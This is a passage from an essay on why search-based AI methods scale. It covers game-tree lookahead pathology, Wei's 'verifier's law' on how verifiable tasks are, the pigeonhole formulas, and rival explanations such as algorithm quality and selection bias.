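Search can also magnify errors that no candidate is exploiting. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that on infinitely many game trees, deeper minimax search makes the choice of move increasingly random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. As the depth increases, all the moves become more likely to receive the same score, and the program then has to pick one at random.

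Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found this effect in a simple game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid with a random 1 or 0 on each square. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws away one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If that square is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The evaluation function counts the 1s on the board.

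Nau compared this with an "incremental" game that has the same moves and evaluation but a different way of filling the board. Each move in the game tree is randomly assigned plus or minus one, and a square is a 1 if the moves leading to it have a positive total. Nearby squares share most of those moves, so they tend to have the same value. The next table gives the chance of choosing correctly 14 moves from the end, when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses.

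| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, a search to depth 12 does no better than tossing a coin. Searching deeper led to worse choices even though the evaluation becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) explains, one level at a time, how looking further ahead can make a program's judgments less accurate. Suppose the evaluation mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time, with independent errors. If a player has two moves and both lose, misjudging either one makes the position look won, so looking one move ahead is wrong 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), compared with 10% for judging the position directly. If both moves win, looking ahead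 is wrong only 1% of the time. With 35 moves that all lose, it is wrong about 97% of the time, which is why the effect is worse in games with many moves.

Chess mostly avoids pathology because its positions aren't independent. A player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most moves, so nearby positions have similar values, as in Nau's incremental game. Some lines also end suddenly in checkmate, which gives the search an exact result. In simulations by Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (*When is it better not to look ahead?*, 2010), pathology was worst with many moves per turn, little similarity between nearby positions and a coarse score. The effect of a coarse score supports the part of the hypothesis about gradation. In the same study, 5.5 to 9.2% of the chess endgame positions were pathological, and a modified version of the African game kalah was pathological throughout when it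 had enough moves per turn.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) found that the UCT rule can fail in this way too, in artificial games. Its theorem matters little in practice because, for a search of 1,000 positions, it requires an exploration setting above 8,000, while MoGo played best at zero. The paper's experiments suggest the problem also occurs under less extreme conditions.

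According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal and Martin Smith showed in 1994 that deeper search improved a chess program's play even when the program gave the final positions in its search random scores. This result is harder to fit into the hypothesis, because the evaluation was worthless by itself. A likely reason for the improvement is that the highest of 40 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of five, so the program favours positions where it has many moves, which is often an advantage in chess. The search had in effect built a crude evaluation from the rules of the game.

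### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made a much broader claim about evaluation in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some answers are far easier to check than to find. Anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku, for example, but testing whether a new diet is healthy could take years. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

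- Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely follows true quality.
- The check can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one, the kind of problem AlphaEvolve works on. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly says verifiability is the best predictor of what AI can learn to do.

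Wei's list is close to the hypothesis here, although he writes mainly about training neural networks. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which have the first four properties. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular benchmarks can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. The law is also difficult to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved problem is unsolvable.

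Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. Lenat did something like this when he programmed the Traveller battles. How hard a task is to check therefore depends on both the task itself and the work people have already put into checking it.

### Perfect checking and failed search

The pigeonhole formulas show that fast, reliable evaluation isn't enough. A program can check any arrangement of 11 pigeons in 10 holes instantly and without error, and it can check a proof that no arrangement works just as reliably. Plain clause learning still fails as the number of holes grows, because Haken's theorem rules out short resolution proofs.

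A count of satisfied clauses doesn't help either. If ten pigeons have a hole each and the eleventh has none, the arrangement satisfies 560 of the 561 clauses, but any change that satisfies the last clause breaks at least one other. A solver looking for a proof needs a measure of how close its learned clauses are to a contradiction, and the number of satisfied clauses doesn't provide one.

Extended resolution has short proofs of the same formulas because it can define new variables, not because its proofs are easier to check. A search therefore needs to be able to reach good candidates as well as judge them reliably. A better test for interesting concepts would not have helped AM find concepts that its heuristics could not produce.

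### Rival explanations

Better algorithms explain some differences that evaluation can't. Knuth's two SAT solvers were given the same problems and the same test for a correct answer, but only the one with clause learning gained from about 20 years of hardware progress. AlphaGo supports the evaluation explanation, since adding the value network made it much stronger without changing the type of search. The two explanations also overlap, because developers found many of their better algorithms by trying changes on thousands of games or problems, so fast and reliable evaluation helped the developers as well as their programs.

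The successful methods mostly work in closed formal domains, with exact rules and no missing facts. Such domains make it possible to evaluate results with little computation, but they don't guarantee it. Go's rules are as exact as those of chess, but Go programs made little progress until they had a usable way to evaluate positions. The elementary mathematics that Eurisko explored was also formal.

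How easily a method runs in parallel is a weaker explanation for which methods improved with more computing power. Genetic programming is easy to divide among processors but has a mixed record, while chess programs are harder to divide and have one of the clearest records of improvement. Parallelism matters more now that much of the growth in computing power comes from adding processors.

Commercial demand helps explain why so many people worked on SAT and SMT solvers, which chip designers and cloud companies use every day. But it can't explain why an unchanged solver does better on a faster machine, or why chess programs improved despite a much smaller market.

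It is also possible that generic search scales and hand-built control layers don't, however they are evaluated. Comparing PRODIGY and COMPOSER helps test this because both learned control rules for the same kind of planner and differed mainly in how they evaluated those rules. COMPOSER's stricter test led to a faster planner in all three domains. Better evaluation therefore improved a control layer, but the experiment didn't measure whether the advantage grew with more compute. The closest evidence on that question comes from chess, where Guid and Bratko found that the value of deeper search depends on the quality of the evaluation function.

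Selection bias is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. People remember alpha-beta and clause learning because they scaled, and have forgotten many generic searches that didn't, including some that may have had excellent evaluations. Knowing whether a method succeeded also makes it easy to rate its evaluation to match. A fair test would choose the methods before anyone knew how they scaled, measure how much computation their evaluations need and how accurate they are on a sample of candidates, and only then add computing power.
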